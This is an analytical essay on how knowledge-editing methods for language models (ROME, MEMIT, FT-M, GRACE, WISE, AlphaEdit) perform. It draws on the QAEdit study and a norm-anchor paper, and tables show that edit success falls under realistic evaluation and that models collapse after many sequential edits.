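*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) used longer answers to test whether the edit itself worked. Yang and colleagues built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three established question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly, so the edits correct real mistakes instead of adding false facts. One edit teaches the model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola.

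On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editors had an average success rate of 38.5% under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in the usual kind of test. The new questions explain little of this drop, because switching to realistic conditions also lowered average success across three models from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

The paper's experiments suggest that where the answer stops matters more than teacher forcing, which the abstract emphasises and in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions as the test is changed one step at a time. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and all figures are percentages.

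| Editor | Correct tokens supplied | Model's own tokens, cut to the right length | Same, judged by GPT-4o-mini | Allowed to finish | Allowed to finish, with an instruction first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

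ROME lost about three points when the model had to use its own tokens and the judge replaced token matching. It lost almost 48 more when the model could continue past the length of the correct answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model began with the correct "April 1st", then said that this date ends at noon on April 2nd.

Some of the fall has little to do with facts, because the judge also has to mark repetitive answers wrong, even if they only repeat the right name. An unedited model may also run on after a bare question, and the prompt instruction, which encourages the model to stop, more than doubled FT-M's score. Comparing these results with answers about facts the model learned before the edit would show how much of the rambling comes from the edit.

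### What happened to the other answers?

The 38.5% figure means that edits often fail to produce a correct full answer to the edited question. This is a failure of efficacy, and a method could have it without changing the model's answers to other questions.

QAEdit's specificity test can't show much about an edit's effect on similar prompts, because its controls are random zsRE questions. For example, the control for the Grete Stern edit is a question about when the clock tower in London was built. After single ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, specificity on QAEdit was 98.2% in the usual test and 92.0% in the realistic test.

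The same experiments on CounterFact are more informative, since its controls are presumably the usual neighbourhood prompts. GRACE, which rarely affects other questions, scores 100% on them, so the score evidently counts answers that stayed the same. Subtracting each published score from 100 gives the share of answers changed by a single edit:

| Model | Editor | Changed, usual test (%) | Changed, realistic test (%) |
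|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | ROME | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| | MEMIT | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7b | ROME | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| | MEMIT | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 6.9 | 15.5 |
| | MEMIT | 8.2 | 17.2 |

In all six rows, the realistic test found at least twice as much change as the usual test. Longer answers offer more chances to differ, and the judge may have counted some harmless differences, so the real increase in damage could be smaller. With the editor WISE, however, the realistic test found less change than the usual one on all three models.

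In the usual test, one FT-M edit to Llama-3-8B changed 8.3% of the control answers in QAEdit but 75.7% of those in CounterFact. Yang and colleagues are therefore too generous to fine-tuning when they describe these single-edit results as consistently favourable.

### What happens after thousands of edits

People who maintain a model would make many corrections, often one at a time. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive QAEdit edits, realistic specificity, measured on unrelated control questions, averaged 21.3% across editors and models. Without GRACE, which kept every control answer but got at most 2.2% of its edits right, the average was about 4%. Since the control questions had nothing to do with the edits, scores this low mean that most of these models had stopped working.

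Later edits also damaged earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT in five batches of 20 and retested every batch after each step. Success on the first batch started high and declined sharply as they applied the later batches.

The longest recent run that tests neighbourhood prompts is in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, where Liu and colleagues applied 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B one by one. The last row shows results with their own add-on, which fixes the length of the value vector that each edit writes.

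| Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 7.18 | 9.39 | 89.79 |
| MEMIT | 50.95 | 50.95 | 49.05 |
| PRUNE | 49.88 | 49.87 | 50.13 |
| RECT | 49.91 | 49.91 | 50.09 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.27 | 58.75 | 49.98 |
| With norm anchors | 97.95 | 82.71 | 60.44 |

MEMIT probably preserved none of the neighbours' answers, even though its specificity is 49.05. Suppose that a model always gives "English" a higher probability than "French", whatever the prompt. It passes the Darrieux edit and its paraphrases and fails on every French-speaking neighbour. If "French" always has the higher probability, the results are reversed. Over many records, efficacy then equals the paraphrase score, and efficacy and specificity add up to 100. The scores for MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT fit this pattern to within 0.01 points, so the models they edited apparently no longer use the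 subject at all.

Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to a feedback loop. For the simplest ROME-style update, with C replaced by the identity matrix, an edit changes the squared size of the weight matrix by

$$\|\hat W\|^2 - \|W\|^2 = \frac{\|v_*\|^2 - \|Wk_*\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value v\* is longer than the old value Wk\*. In the reported measurements, a larger matrix led the editor to produce longer new values, so the matrix grew roughly exponentially. Other subjects receive a fraction α of each change, so the same overlap between two subjects does more harm as the changes get larger.

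A test after one edit can't detect this loop. On 1,000 separate CounterFact edits, the add-on changed specificity by only −0.06 points for MEMIT and −0.18 for AlphaEdit, so there was no reason to adopt it based on those results. When edits accumulated, it delayed collapse from about 400 edits to 1,500 for MEMIT, and from about 4,000 to beyond the end of the run for AlphaEdit.

The number of edits isn't enough to predict the damage either. MEMIT collapsed after about 400 edits made one at a time, but 2,000 edits in a single batch left Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pairwise accuracy on neighbours only 1.6 points below the unedited model's. A neighbourhood score should therefore be reported with both the number of edits and the batch size. Even then, a user who makes, say, 50 edits a week couldn't predict the effect from either MEMIT result.
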